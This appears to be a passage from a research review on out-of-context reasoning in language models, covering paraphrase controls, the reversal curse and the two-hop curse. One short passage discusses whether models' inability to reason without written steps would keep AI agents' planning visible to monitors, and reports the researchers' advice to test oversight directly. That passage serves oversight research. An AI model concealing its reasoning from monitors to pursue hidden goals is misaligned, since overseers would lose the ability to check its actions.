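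Their largest dataset was a taxonomy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, which they disguised with nonsense words. The added inferences helped with reversals and syllogisms here too. Questions about a category remained hard when the training set gave only its parent category.

This result is good for anyone who wants a more useful model, but it would be badly misleading as a measurement of out-of-context reasoning. The model that wrote the extra data did the reasoning in context, and the fine-tuned model may only have had to remember the result. Lampinen and colleagues are clear about this, and they compare fine-tuning with and without the additions. The danger is greater in experiments that ask only for "varied" sentences, because the model writing them may add a few inferences that nobody asked for.

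### Controls for rewording

The most basic control is to hold the amount of training text fixed. If an experimenter adds 300 rewordings to a training set and accuracy rises, the cause could be the variety or just the extra training. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing copies with rewordings one for one. Matching the number of tokens is safer still, since rewordings are often longer than the original.

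Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, matched tokens in this way. They continued the pretraining of OLMo-2 models on 36 recent documents (computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports) that the models had not seen before. In one condition the models saw only copies of each document, and in another they saw the document and nine paraphrases of it. Other conditions included what Lee and colleagues call auxiliary views, which explain the same material as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers.

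One experiment resumed the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model with its original settings, including a batch size of 1,024 text sequences per parameter update. Paraphrasing made no real difference to the model's score on multiple-choice questions that required an inference. The model scored 41.3% before training on the documents, 42.1% after training on copies, 41.7% after training on the documents and their paraphrases, and 50.9% after training on auxiliary views alone.

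Paraphrasing did help with smaller batches, at least in models of 7 billion parameters or more. Models trained on copies got worse after about 20 exposures to each document, while models trained on paraphrases kept improving until about 40. At a batch size of 256 this advantage almost disappeared, probably because each batch contained much more unrelated text, which also protects against overfitting. Lee and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Allen-Zhu and Li, who found a large benefit, used a batch size of 96, while a 2024 study that found paraphrases harmful used 2,048. The gain from paraphrasing in one study may therefore not carry over to another, so experimenters should include a condition with copies.

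That condition should also run long enough. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model trained on the same statement in two formats in one condition and on 24 varied examples in the other.

They then asked questions that required using the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict score required the right conclusion, and a lenient one also accepted a reply that merely stated the fact. After training on the repeated statement, the lenient score was 26 to 28 points higher than the strict one, so the model could often state the fact without being able to use it. After training on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Extending the repetition from 24 training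 steps to 192 did not consistently improve results on the questions that required using the fact, although this was tested in a single run.

Some of the varied examples spelled out a consequence of the fact, so they did not test rewording alone. O'Neill and colleagues therefore ran another comparison in which the 24 examples only restated the fact or asked for it directly. With 192 steps in both conditions, the gap fell from 27.4 points to 5.4, so most of the narrowing did not depend on spelling out consequences. The gap is an imperfect measure, since it would also shrink if the model stated the fact less often. O'Neill and colleagues also did not control how far training moved the parameters, which may have differed between the two conditions.

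Templates are safer than a language model here too. For a reversal test, every template should keep the two items in the same order, as in "Ilse Varnhold keeps the Corrany lighthouse" and "Ilse Varnhold looks after the Corrany lighthouse". Templates give less variety, but this may not matter much. Allen-Zhu and Li built their synthetic biographies from templates and shuffled the order of the attributes, but always put the person's name first. The model therefore got the benefit of a varied order without ever seeing a reversed fact.

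If a language model writes the rewordings, it should see only one fact at a time. A model that has read only that Ilse Varnhold keeps the Corrany lighthouse can add that the lighthouse is green only by chance. This precaution does not help in a semi-synthetic test, where the model already knows the second fact.

Researchers then need to check the finished documents for conclusions that the test is meant to leave unstated. Lee and colleagues counted how often the answer to each test question appeared in each type of training text. The answers appeared less often in the auxiliary views than in the original documents or the paraphrases, so more frequent repetition of the answers does not explain why the views did better. But a count like this can miss a conclusion stated in different words, and it includes places where the answer appears for an unrelated reason.

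A more thorough audit would give another language model one training document at a time and ask it the test question. If the question depends on two invented facts, no single document should be enough to answer it, and the experimenter can remove any that lets the model do so. This method fails for the Norwegian keeper, because the auditing model can come up with Oslo from its own knowledge. In that case, the experimenter should search the documents for "Oslo" and for descriptions of the city.

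Experimenters might also be able to avoid rewording the tested facts. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people to the training set, with five varied and shuffled biographies each, and left the original people with their single, unchanged biographies. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the added people only, and its accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The added text had to resemble the biographies, as general text did not have this effect. If this also works when fine-tuning an existing model, an experimenter could reword only the facts that the test does not use, and check the few sentences about the tested facts by hand. This may be difficult on a small scale, since in the chatbot experiments, demonstrations for three chatbots did not improve results for the other seven without rewordings.

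### Whether rewording is necessary or sufficient

Berglund and colleagues concluded that paraphrasing was "necessary and sufficient for out-of-context reasoning in our setup", but it is not necessary in every setup, nor is it always sufficient.

Their own paper contains one exception to the first half. In a separate experiment, two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, with no paraphrases. Demonstrations for 40 of the chatbots showed which source was right more often. Berglund and colleagues then asked GPT-3 what the other 20 chatbots do. It chose the more reliable source's description 98% of the time when that source was always right, and 92% of the time when it was right three times out of four. The model had drawn a conclusion about the sources from its training data and applied it to the other 20 chatbots. This test was easier than the main one, however,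 because the model only had to name the task, not perform it.

Allen-Zhu and Li also got a model to answer questions about people without rewording their biographies. They mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the training data from the beginning, instead of adding them afterwards. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, with only one biography per person. These questions and answers are a kind of auxiliary demonstration. They covered 50,000 people, which may be why they worked without rewordings when demonstrations for three chatbots did not. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned without added inferences scored above chance on the syllogisms, although some of this may reflect associations between words rather than logic.

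Rewording alone was enough to raise GPT-3's accuracy only to 17% when the prompt named the chatbot. Performance was poor when the model had to combine two facts. Accuracy was at most 9% for the chatbots with aliases, even with demonstrations, and it was 38.8% for Zhang and colleagues' invented countries after training on ten wordings of every fact.

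## The reversal curse and its re-examinations

Rewording the chatbot descriptions helped GPT-3 act on them, but rewording does not help with reversal if every version keeps the two items in the same order. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023, based on three experiments. Researchers have since reproduced it many times, but they disagree about its cause, its extent, and what a model has learned when it passes a reversal test.

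### Invented celebrities

For the first experiment, Berglund and colleagues divided invented facts into three subsets of 30. In one subset the name always came first, as with Daphne Barrington. In another the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Facts in the third subset appeared in both orders, in separate documents. Each fact in the first two subsets had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order as the original. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all three subsets and tested it on the first two, with ten held-out prompts per fact. The largest model gave these exact-match scores:

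| Order in training | Tested in the same order | Tested in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. When the prompt contained the fact, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it almost perfectly, so the questions were not too hard.

A score of zero is worse than the 3.3% expected from picking at random among the right 30 names. GPT-3 had probably learned to answer with the kind of name that followed a description in training. Those names all came from the other two subsets, so answering with one of them was always wrong. The models also gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name.

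### What a score of zero can establish

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result is hard to prove, since some setting they did not try might work. They varied the training settings, the model size and the model family, rewrote facts as questions and answers, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, but none of these changes helped.

The third subset addresses the more specific objection that a model might learn from fine-tuning that invented facts come in only one order, even though pretraining text often gives facts in both. The 30 facts shown both ways are auxiliary demonstrations that invented facts can be reversed too, but 30 may be too few to teach this. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a much higher proportion in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They paired made-up code names at random and trained a model on every pair in the forward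 direction and on half of the pairs in reverse as well. The model still scored 0% in reverse on the other half.

The number of facts also limits the conclusion. Ten prompts about the same celebrity are not ten independent tests, so it is safer to count each fact once. With no successes in 30 facts, the highest success rate $p$ that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05,$$

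which gives a $p$ of about 9.5%. The larger dataset had 100 facts per subset, which lowers the limit to about 3%, though only for the smallest GPT-3 model. The experiment therefore rules out reliable reversal under these conditions, but not an occasional success.

The reversal test also measures only what the model outputs. Berglund and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict what people would write, so a model could infer the reversed fact without stating it.

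Finally, the answer to the reversed question has to follow from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always produce a valid inverse. If the training text says that Ilse Varnhold is a lighthouse keeper, a model should not answer "Ilse Varnhold" whenever someone asks for a lighthouse keeper. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions meant to fit only one person.

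### Real celebrities

The second experiment involved no training. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It named a parent 79% of the time, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child, ten times per parent. It named the celebrity at least once for 33% of the pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son.

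The 79% covers all the questions about parents, while the 33% covers only the pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the forward direction. Its forward score on those pairs is therefore 100% by construction. Selecting pairs this way can create a gap on its own. Suppose a model recalls any fact 60% of the time in each direction, independently. If the experimenter keeps only the facts recalled forwards, the model will score 100% forwards and 60% in reverse, even though it has no directional weakness. GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 models, which were not used to select the pairs, also did better at naming parents, so selection is less likely to explain the whole gap. However, these models can probably recall many of the same facts as GPT-4.

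The prompt may have lowered the reverse score further. It asked for any child, so a model that kept naming a celebrity's sibling got no credit. The answer in one of its worked examples was also "I don't know", which could make a model more likely to answer the same way about obscure people.

The larger problem is that celebrities appear in far more text than their parents do. Berglund and colleagues suspect that pretraining text rarely puts the parent first, which would make this a case of the reversal curse. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) instead attributes asymmetries between equivalent facts to differences in how often the subject and the object appear in the pretraining data. The two questions also use different relations, "mother" or "father" in one and "child" in the other. In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*,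 Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated name order from relation by varying the order of the names independently of whether the sentence said "parent" or "child". For example, a model trained on "A is B's child" can be asked a question that uses "parent" but still gives A and asks for B.

Golovneva and colleagues provide evidence that order matters for real facts too. They pretrained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and another on the same text plus a copy with the word order reversed, except that names stayed intact in a small part of the copy. The reversed copy showed the model parents' names before celebrities' names without changing how often each person appeared relative to the others. A question counted as correct if any of ten attempts was right. Accuracy at naming the celebrity from the parent's name rose from 3.2% to 10.4%, while accuracy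 at naming the parent rose only from 2.7% to 3.8%. A third model, trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, scored 3.9% in both directions, so the extra training does not explain the improvement.

That third model showed no gap between the directions, but only because it knew hardly any of the facts. A test on real facts can therefore miss the reversal curse in a weak model and exaggerate it in a strong one. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative because they did not know what was in the models' training data. This experiment provides much weaker evidence than their first, in which they controlled the order of every fact.

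### Reversed instructions

The third experiment replaced facts with instructions. In one training set, each instruction gave the question first, such as an instruction to answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". In the other, each instruction gave the answer first, such as an instruction to answer with "Charlotte's Web" when the model sees that question. Each set had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included an example of the question followed by its answer. Berglund and colleagues tested the models on the other 100.

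Llama-1 models scored above 80% when the instructions put the question before the answer and below 7% when they put the answer first. The correct answers in the second case were probably lucky guesses. For example, when a question is about a children's book, a model can sometimes guess correctly by picking a children's book from the answers it saw in training.

This result rules out some explanations that remain possible for the celebrity experiment. Fame plays no role, and the model was given a thousand examples of how to follow the instructions. The model also does not have to infer an inverse relation, because in both versions the instruction is to give the answer when it sees the question. The versions differ in the order of the text. This suggests that the failure is not mainly about logic, although Berglund and colleagues also describe the reversal curse as a failure of logical deduction.

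"The Reversal Curse" tentatively explains the effect by noting that training on "A is B" adjusts the model to predict B from A. The update may store information about B with A, but it isn't optimized to store information about A with B, even if that would be useful later.

### How well the failure replicates

The basic result has held up across many models. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters on invented celebrities. Reverse accuracy was 0.0% for facts with the name first and at most 4.0% for facts with the description first. Lampinen and colleagues also got a result close to zero with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In experiments with different facts, *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) reports 0.0% for small models trained on two-token names, whatever the number of layers. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models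 via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that paired 100 husbands and wives at random. After training only on sentences that named the husband second, Llama-3.2-1B could not name the wives.

Many of the replications reuse the 2023 celebrity dataset, so they are not fully independent, but the studies with code names, two-token names and married couples do not share its peculiarities. A more serious limitation is that the models fine-tuned in the 2025 and 2026 studies are mostly small, and none is a frontier model from those years. The evidence firmly supports the narrow claim that ordinary training on facts in one order does not usually let a model produce the first item when given the second. It does not establish whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but cannot retrieve it.

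### Missing knowledge or poor recall

Lin and colleagues tested this by changing the form of the question. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the name-first and description-first celebrities, leaving out the subset with both orders. They asked each question both as an open question and with four options drawn from the same subset. Random guessing among the options would score 25%. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the six models, each averaged over three seeds.

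| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | the description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | the name | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | the description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

Giving models multiple-choice options almost removed the reversal curse for name-first facts. Models that could not name the director of *A Journey Through Time* usually picked Daphne Barrington from a list. Lin and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot understand that A and B are equivalent, and conclude that the problem is more likely to be recall.

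But the model may have answered correctly without reversing the fact. With Barrington's name among the options, it can recall her description in the direction it learned and check whether it matches the question. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name, even when the question gave a description. For name-first celebrities, this happened in 82 to 97% of such cases. The multiple-choice result therefore shows that the model can use the fact flexibly when it has the right starting point, but not that it can get from the description alone to the name.

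One alternative explanation is that the model picks the name that appeared most often alongside the description in training. Lin and colleagues point out that this should work equally well for facts stated with the description first, since the name and description appear together just as often in those facts. The models scored close to chance on them, so co-occurrence cannot be the whole explanation. The tendency to start from names explains these scores better, because description-first training does not teach a model to recall a description from a name.

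The strangest result is in the bottom row of the table, where the models could answer the open question but did little better than chance when choosing from options that included the right answer. LLaMA-2 13B correctly named Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when asked the open question. Given options, it chose Leona Hargrove in one version of the question. In another version, where it wrote out its reasoning, it attributed the symphony to Xavier Pendleton and chose him. An experimenter who used only multiple choice would have concluded that the model had never learned the fact.

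Further training did little to fix the problem. Extending training from 3 epochs to 20 left the scores near chance. Adding multiple-choice questions about other celebrities improved the scores on those celebrities but not on the original ones. Two 70-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern, so the problem is not confined to small models.

### The effect of the training objective

If Daphne Barrington's name always comes before her description, a model trained only to predict the next token never has to predict her name from the description. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested whether this causes the reversal curse. They used GLM, a family of models that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in a blank from the text on both sides of it. They trained GLM on the 2023 celebrities in both ways and tested it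 on the name-first facts.

| Model | Training objective | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | next token | 69% | 0% |
| GLM-2B | filling in blanks | 72% | 88% |
| GLM-10B | next token | 72% | 0% |
| GLM-10B | filling in blanks | 63% | 74% |

The models and the facts were the same, so the training method must account for the difference. Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama, which normally learns to predict each word only from the text before it, to fill in blanks during fine-tuning. Reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 68% for the 7-billion-parameter model and to 72% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

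This shows that the failure is not inherent in the facts or the test, but it is less clear that the successful models made an inference. When the blank covers "Daphne Barrington", the model has to predict her name from the description, as in the reversed question. It has practised the test direction without seeing a sentence in that order, so a right answer is closer to recall than it first appears.

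The benefit was also narrow. When the training text put the description before the name and the test gave the name and asked for the description, neither GLM nor the adapted Llama improved noticeably on exact match, although the adapted Llama gave the right description a higher probability. Lv and colleagues suggest that this is because many true descriptions can fit a name, while a description usually points to one person. On maths problems that gave the answer and asked for a missing quantity, the adapted training raised accuracy only from 5.3% to 6.5%.

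Their small translation test also suggests that training in one direction can help in the other. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 Chinese-to-English phrases raised Llama's English-to-Chinese accuracy on the same phrases from 51% to 63%. Llama already knew some Chinese, so fine-tuning may have taught it the task format or made existing knowledge easier to use.

### One fact or two

A model that answers correctly in both directions may store the fact once and use that record either way, or it may store a separate record for each direction. To try to distinguish these possibilities, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared next-token prediction with two kinds of training that hide part of the text. One used BERT-Large, an older model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. The other used Gemma-3 4B, which predicts from left to right. Gemma's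 training text gave each fact twice in a row, first with parts hidden and then complete, and the model had to predict the complete version.

They used four datasets, including the invented celebrities and the comparisons between nonsense things such as "femp" and "glon". They trained small models from scratch on the simplest set, which had 1,000 entities and 20 relations. Every dataset included many facts in both directions to teach the models that the relations were reversible. In the simplest set, all but 200 of the 20,000 facts appeared in both directions. Models trained with next-token prediction still scored near zero in reverse on the held-out facts. On the celebrities, BERT reached 86.4% and Gemma 45.0%.

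Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without ever hiding the first item. The models could still see both items and had to predict other hidden parts. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they ran this test. The models therefore needed to practice predicting the first item from the rest of the sentence, and seeing text on both sides was not enough.

A simpler explanation for BERT is that a model may be unable to produce a word it has never had to predict, whatever it has learned about that word. Another test supports this: a BERT-style model whose training never hid the second item could not supply it, even in the order used in training. The explanation fits Gemma less well, because Gemma still had to write the first item in the complete version of the sentence, although it could copy the item from the version just before.

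To look for a shared record, they compared the models' internal states just before the answer. Let $f$ be the state for a fact, $f_{\text{rev}}$ the state for its reverse, and $g$ the state for some other fact. They trained a linear classifier to tell the differences

$$f - f_{\text{rev}} \quad\text{and}\quad f - g$$

apart. If the model used one consistent operation to reverse facts, the first difference should have a recognizable direction. In the left-to-right models, the classifier could not distinguish reversed facts from unrelated ones. In the BERT-style models, it mostly confused them with other facts about the same first item. A fact and its reverse were also far apart in both kinds of model. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored two entries.

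The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. Just before the answer, the model is about to produce B in one direction and A in the other, so the two states could differ even if both answers came from a single record. Coda-Forno and colleagues also note that a linear classifier would miss a nonlinear link between the two directions.

Another of their checks showed that the models had learned more than an association between A and B. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the successful models did not answer "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than. They gave the first item only when the question called for the inverse relation. Coda-Forno and colleagues concede that BERT's behaviour could count as generalization, in which case how it stores the facts is a separate question.

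### Reversal without training in reverse

Two studies got models to reverse facts without training them to predict the first item from the second. Wang and Sun gave every person and relation its own token, so the model did not have to combine the parts of a name to represent a person. They trained ordinary next-token models on many facts in both directions and on others in only one, then tested the missing directions. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the right answer's place in the model's ranking, so a perfect score is 1. When Wang and Sun gave people two-token names that shared parts with other people's names, accuracy fell to zero.

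Wang and Sun argue that a model represents a person differently when reading the name and when producing it, and fails to connect the two. Names with shared parts make this worse, because learning about one person also changes what the model stores about others. On this view, models can learn the rule that facts are reversible, but have trouble applying it to names. Wang and Sun therefore think that methods such as adding reversed text work around the problem without solving it.

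Wang and Sun's success is hard to reconcile with the near-zero score on Coda-Forno and colleagues' simplest dataset, which also used single tokens and showed nearly all of its facts in both directions. The cause is unclear, but Wang and Sun used more entities, even in their smallest dataset, and trained for three million steps. They also reported the best test score of any saved version of the model, which makes the result look somewhat better than if they had chosen a version without seeing the test scores.

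Ma and colleagues trained a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, on facts about couples with real first names, such as that Alice's husband is Bob. They also trained it on two statements that seem to add no information: the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and the name of Bob is Bob. No training sentence required the model to produce Alice's name from Bob's. When asked for Bob's wife, the model was right about half the time, compared with about 1% for guessing among 100 wives.

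They also give a mathematical account of why such statements help. In a simplified one-layer model, they compare the score (logit) that the model gives to the right wife with the score it gives to another:

$$h = \text{logit}(\text{right wife}) - \text{logit}(\text{another wife}).$$

After the model is trained only on statements about husbands, $h$ is exactly zero, so the model is no more likely to name Alice than any other wife. Adding training statements that map each person to themselves makes $h$ positive. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband", which a pretrained model may have learned from other text.

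This is the strongest evidence so far that a next-token model can infer a reversed fact, but the result depends heavily on the details of the experiment. Replacing the statement about Alice's husband with the more natural "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. Accuracy was near 100% when the names were single-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small.

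The extra statements also teach a shortcut. The answer to "The wife of Alice's husband is?" appears in the question, so the model can copy it. Ma and colleagues checked for this by counting how often the model said that Bob's wife was Bob. It did so almost every time early in training, before it learned to name Alice. With the version of the statements that failed, it still gave this answer about 60% of the time at the end of training.

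## The two-hop curse and its revision

The basic result of the reversal curse has held up since 2023, but the two-hop curse is less settled. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) reported in *The Two-Hop Curse* that language models cannot chain two invented facts learned from separate documents unless they write out the steps. By September 2025 they had retitled the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The revised version still reports the failure, but its conclusion is more qualified, mainly because of a new experiment in which models chained an invented fact to a real one.

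### What the two abstracts conclude

The November 2024 abstract reports that, without CoT, models failed completely on invented facts and nine released models did poorly on real facts. It concludes that language models probably "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning", where "latent" means without written steps. The 2025 abstract limits the failure to chains in which both facts are invented. Because models can succeed when only one fact is invented, it calls them "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning", though it leaves open how this ability changes with model size. It also warns that an artificial experiment can make a model look less able than it is.

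According to both versions, a score above chance on invented facts would be conclusive evidence of latent reasoning. The first version's main conclusion was based on a score at chance, though neither version states that such a score would be conclusive evidence against latent reasoning.

The first version suggested that if models cannot reason without writing, AI agents would have to plan in text that people can monitor, which would make it harder for them to pursue hidden goals. In the forum post announcing the revision, Balesni and colleagues say that relying on this would have been a mistake. They recommend testing oversight directly, by having agents attempt tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning.

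### The test on invented facts

Each chain links a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. Two of the four question types are one-hop and ask who Russ is married to or where Hay was born. The other two ask where Russ's spouse was born, one with an instruction to answer step by step and the other with an instruction to answer directly. Templates gave 30 wordings of each question and answer.

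For 450 "demonstrated" chains, the training data included all four types. For the other 243, it included only the one-hop questions, and the two-hop questions served as the test set.

| Chains | Number | Question types in training | Wordings | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 450 | 4 | 30 | 54,000 |
| Undemonstrated | 243 | 2 | 30 | 14,580 |
| Total | 693 | | | 68,580 |

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these pairs. All four models recalled the one-hop facts almost perfectly. They usually answered the two-hop questions correctly with CoT, although GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Without CoT, all four performed at chance. For the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct city was no more likely than a city taken from another question.

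Without CoT, Llama answered none of the 243 test chains correctly, so the calculation used earlier for the reversal curse puts an upper limit of about 1.2% on its true accuracy. The one-hop and CoT scores rule out missing facts or a misunderstood question as the cause.

The demonstrations did not help the model answer directly. They included 13,500 examples of a two-hop question answered directly, 30 for each of 450 chains. A model can learn these without chaining, by memorizing the birthplace of each person's spouse as one more fact about that person. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama without the CoT examples, and then without any two-hop examples. Both changes made its CoT answers much worse, but its direct answers stayed at chance.

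### Two attempts to fix the failure

A language model's layers run in a fixed order, so to answer the question about Russ's spouse in one forward pass, the model has to look up Hay in one layer and Hay's birthplace in a later one. If it stores the birthplace only in layers before the one where it finds Hay, it can't use that fact. Balesni and colleagues reasoned that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time. Poor ordering alone would therefore leave accuracy near 50%, not zero.

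They tested this by training Llama in stages. They taught it the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24, and finally the two-hop questions while updating all layers. They went through the stages twice to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned earlier. A comparison model went through the same stages with all layers updated throughout. Forcing the facts into the right order lowered the loss slightly, but accuracy on direct answers stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made both models worse at one-hop and CoT questions, which partly confounds the test of ordering.

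The second attempt trained the model to identify the bridge entity internally. When the model reads "Russ's spouse", its internal state should come to represent Hay. Balesni and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded this:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + c\,L_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss on the text, $L_{\text{aux}}$ measures how poorly the state at layer 10 represents the bridge entity, and $c$ is the weight on $L_{\text{aux}}$. One version of $L_{\text{aux}}$ trained the state to predict the word "Hay" when passed through the model's output layer, and the other trained it to resemble the model's input vector for "Hay".

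Neither version raised accuracy. The extra loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to the level expected by chance on the test questions, so the model had not learned to identify the bridge entity in new questions. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model that did identify Hay would complete the second hop to Showing.

### Facts that appear together

The models did better when the two facts appeared together. In one experiment, each training document stated both facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing. Another experiment used no fine-tuning and put the two facts in the prompt, along with those of ten other chains, in random order. Llama scored above zero without CoT in both experiments.

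The prompt version checks whether the model can combine two such facts without writing out its reasoning, though it does not test out-of-context reasoning. The prompt names 11 birthplaces, so a random guess among them would be right 9% of the time.

The same-document version keeps the facts out of the prompt, but training can link Russ directly to Showing, a shortcut that separate documents are meant to prevent. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation. It works only if the city comes after the person's name, since the reversal curse would otherwise interfere with that link.

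To make the documents more like ordinary text, they put other material between the two facts. Sentences about the couple's heights and their love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy to about 5%, and facts about ten others lowered it to chance, although the right answers remained somewhat more probable than random ones.

A reader commenting on Balesni and colleagues' forum post pointed out that these results could still reflect association, since a model that remembers only which names and cities appeared in the same document would sometimes pick the right city. The reader suggested comparing the score with a random choice from the document, and the researchers agreed that they should have done this. The reader then repeated the experiment with three other couples and a different seed. Accuracy rose to about 25%, which the reader took as a sign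 of real two-hop reasoning.

But a document about four couples contains four birthplaces, so a model that remembered the document and picked a city at random would also score 25%. If the other couples changed from one wording to the next, association could score higher, because Showing would appear with Russ more often than any other city. The reader later proposed a better test, which counts how often the model gives a wrong city from the same document. If the same four couples always appear together and the model names Showing much more often than the other three cities, simple association cannot explain the difference.

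### One invented fact and one real one

A semi-synthetic experiment changed the paper's conclusion. Balesni and colleagues built 17 datasets, each linking about 20 invented people to real things such as countries or programming languages. For example, one dataset stated that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one dataset at a time and asked it about attributes of the real things, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Llama had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no document could have linked Nadia to him, and the training data contained no two-hop questions.

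Across 63 question types, Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without chain-of-thought reasoning.

The 20% understates how often the model chained facts it knew. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, the model knew both facts for about 64% of the questions (0.99 × 0.65). In that case, it correctly answered about 31% of the questions for which it knew both facts (20/64).

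That figure treats every right answer as a success, and some were probably guesses. Shi repeated the test in 2026 with 18 sets of 20 facts. Llama 3 8B scored 17% after ordinary fine-tuning, but it had already scored 8% before learning any of the invented facts. Suppose a model has both facts for a share $k$ of the questions, chains them in a share $s$ of those, and guesses the rest with success rate $g$. Its accuracy is then

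$$a = ks + (1-ks)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{a-g}{k(1-g)}.$$

With $a = 0.20$, $k = 0.64$ and a guessing rate of 0.08, $s$ is about 0.20, which would mean the model chained the facts in about one in five answerable questions. This estimate is well above zero, but it is rough, since the two studies may have scored answers differently and accuracy varied widely between types of question.

The revised paper leaves unclear whether the prompts in its semi-synthetic test contained the facts being tested. According to its appendix, the evaluations after fine-tuning put 20 training examples in the prompt. This is harmless when there are thousands of training examples, but each training set in the semi-synthetic test had only about 20 facts, so the same procedure would have put most of them in the prompt. The description may apply only to the fully invented chains. Anyone repeating the experiment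 should still make sure that the prompt does not contain the fact being tested.

### New facts in either position

The semi-synthetic design came from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). Balesni and colleagues always invented the first fact, whereas Feng and colleagues tried the invented fact in both positions, using 20 invented people and 20 real cities paired at random.

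In the first-hop dataset, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then has to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". In the second-hop dataset, it learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and has to name the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji Temple. The model already knows where the temple is, and the new fact is the second step.

Feng and colleagues ranked the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave them and recorded the position of the right one, counting from zero. The mean rank is 0 for a perfect model and 9.5 for random ordering. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, and repeated the training with some layers frozen so that they could not change.

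| Frozen layers | New fact first: recall | New fact first: two-hop | New fact second: recall | New fact second: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

With no layers frozen, the model always ranked the right language first. It was less reliable when the new fact came second, but still far better than chance. The untrained model scored close to 9.5 on every measure, so the names alone did not reveal the answers.

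The choice of which layers to freeze made no difference to recall, but it determined how the model could use a fact. Facts stored only in the last eight layers were of little use as a first step, and facts stored only in the first 24 were of little use as a second step. Ordinary fine-tuning changed both groups of layers, so the model could usually use a fact in either step. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained may therefore have already stored the facts in suitable places, which may be why forcing them into the right order did not help.

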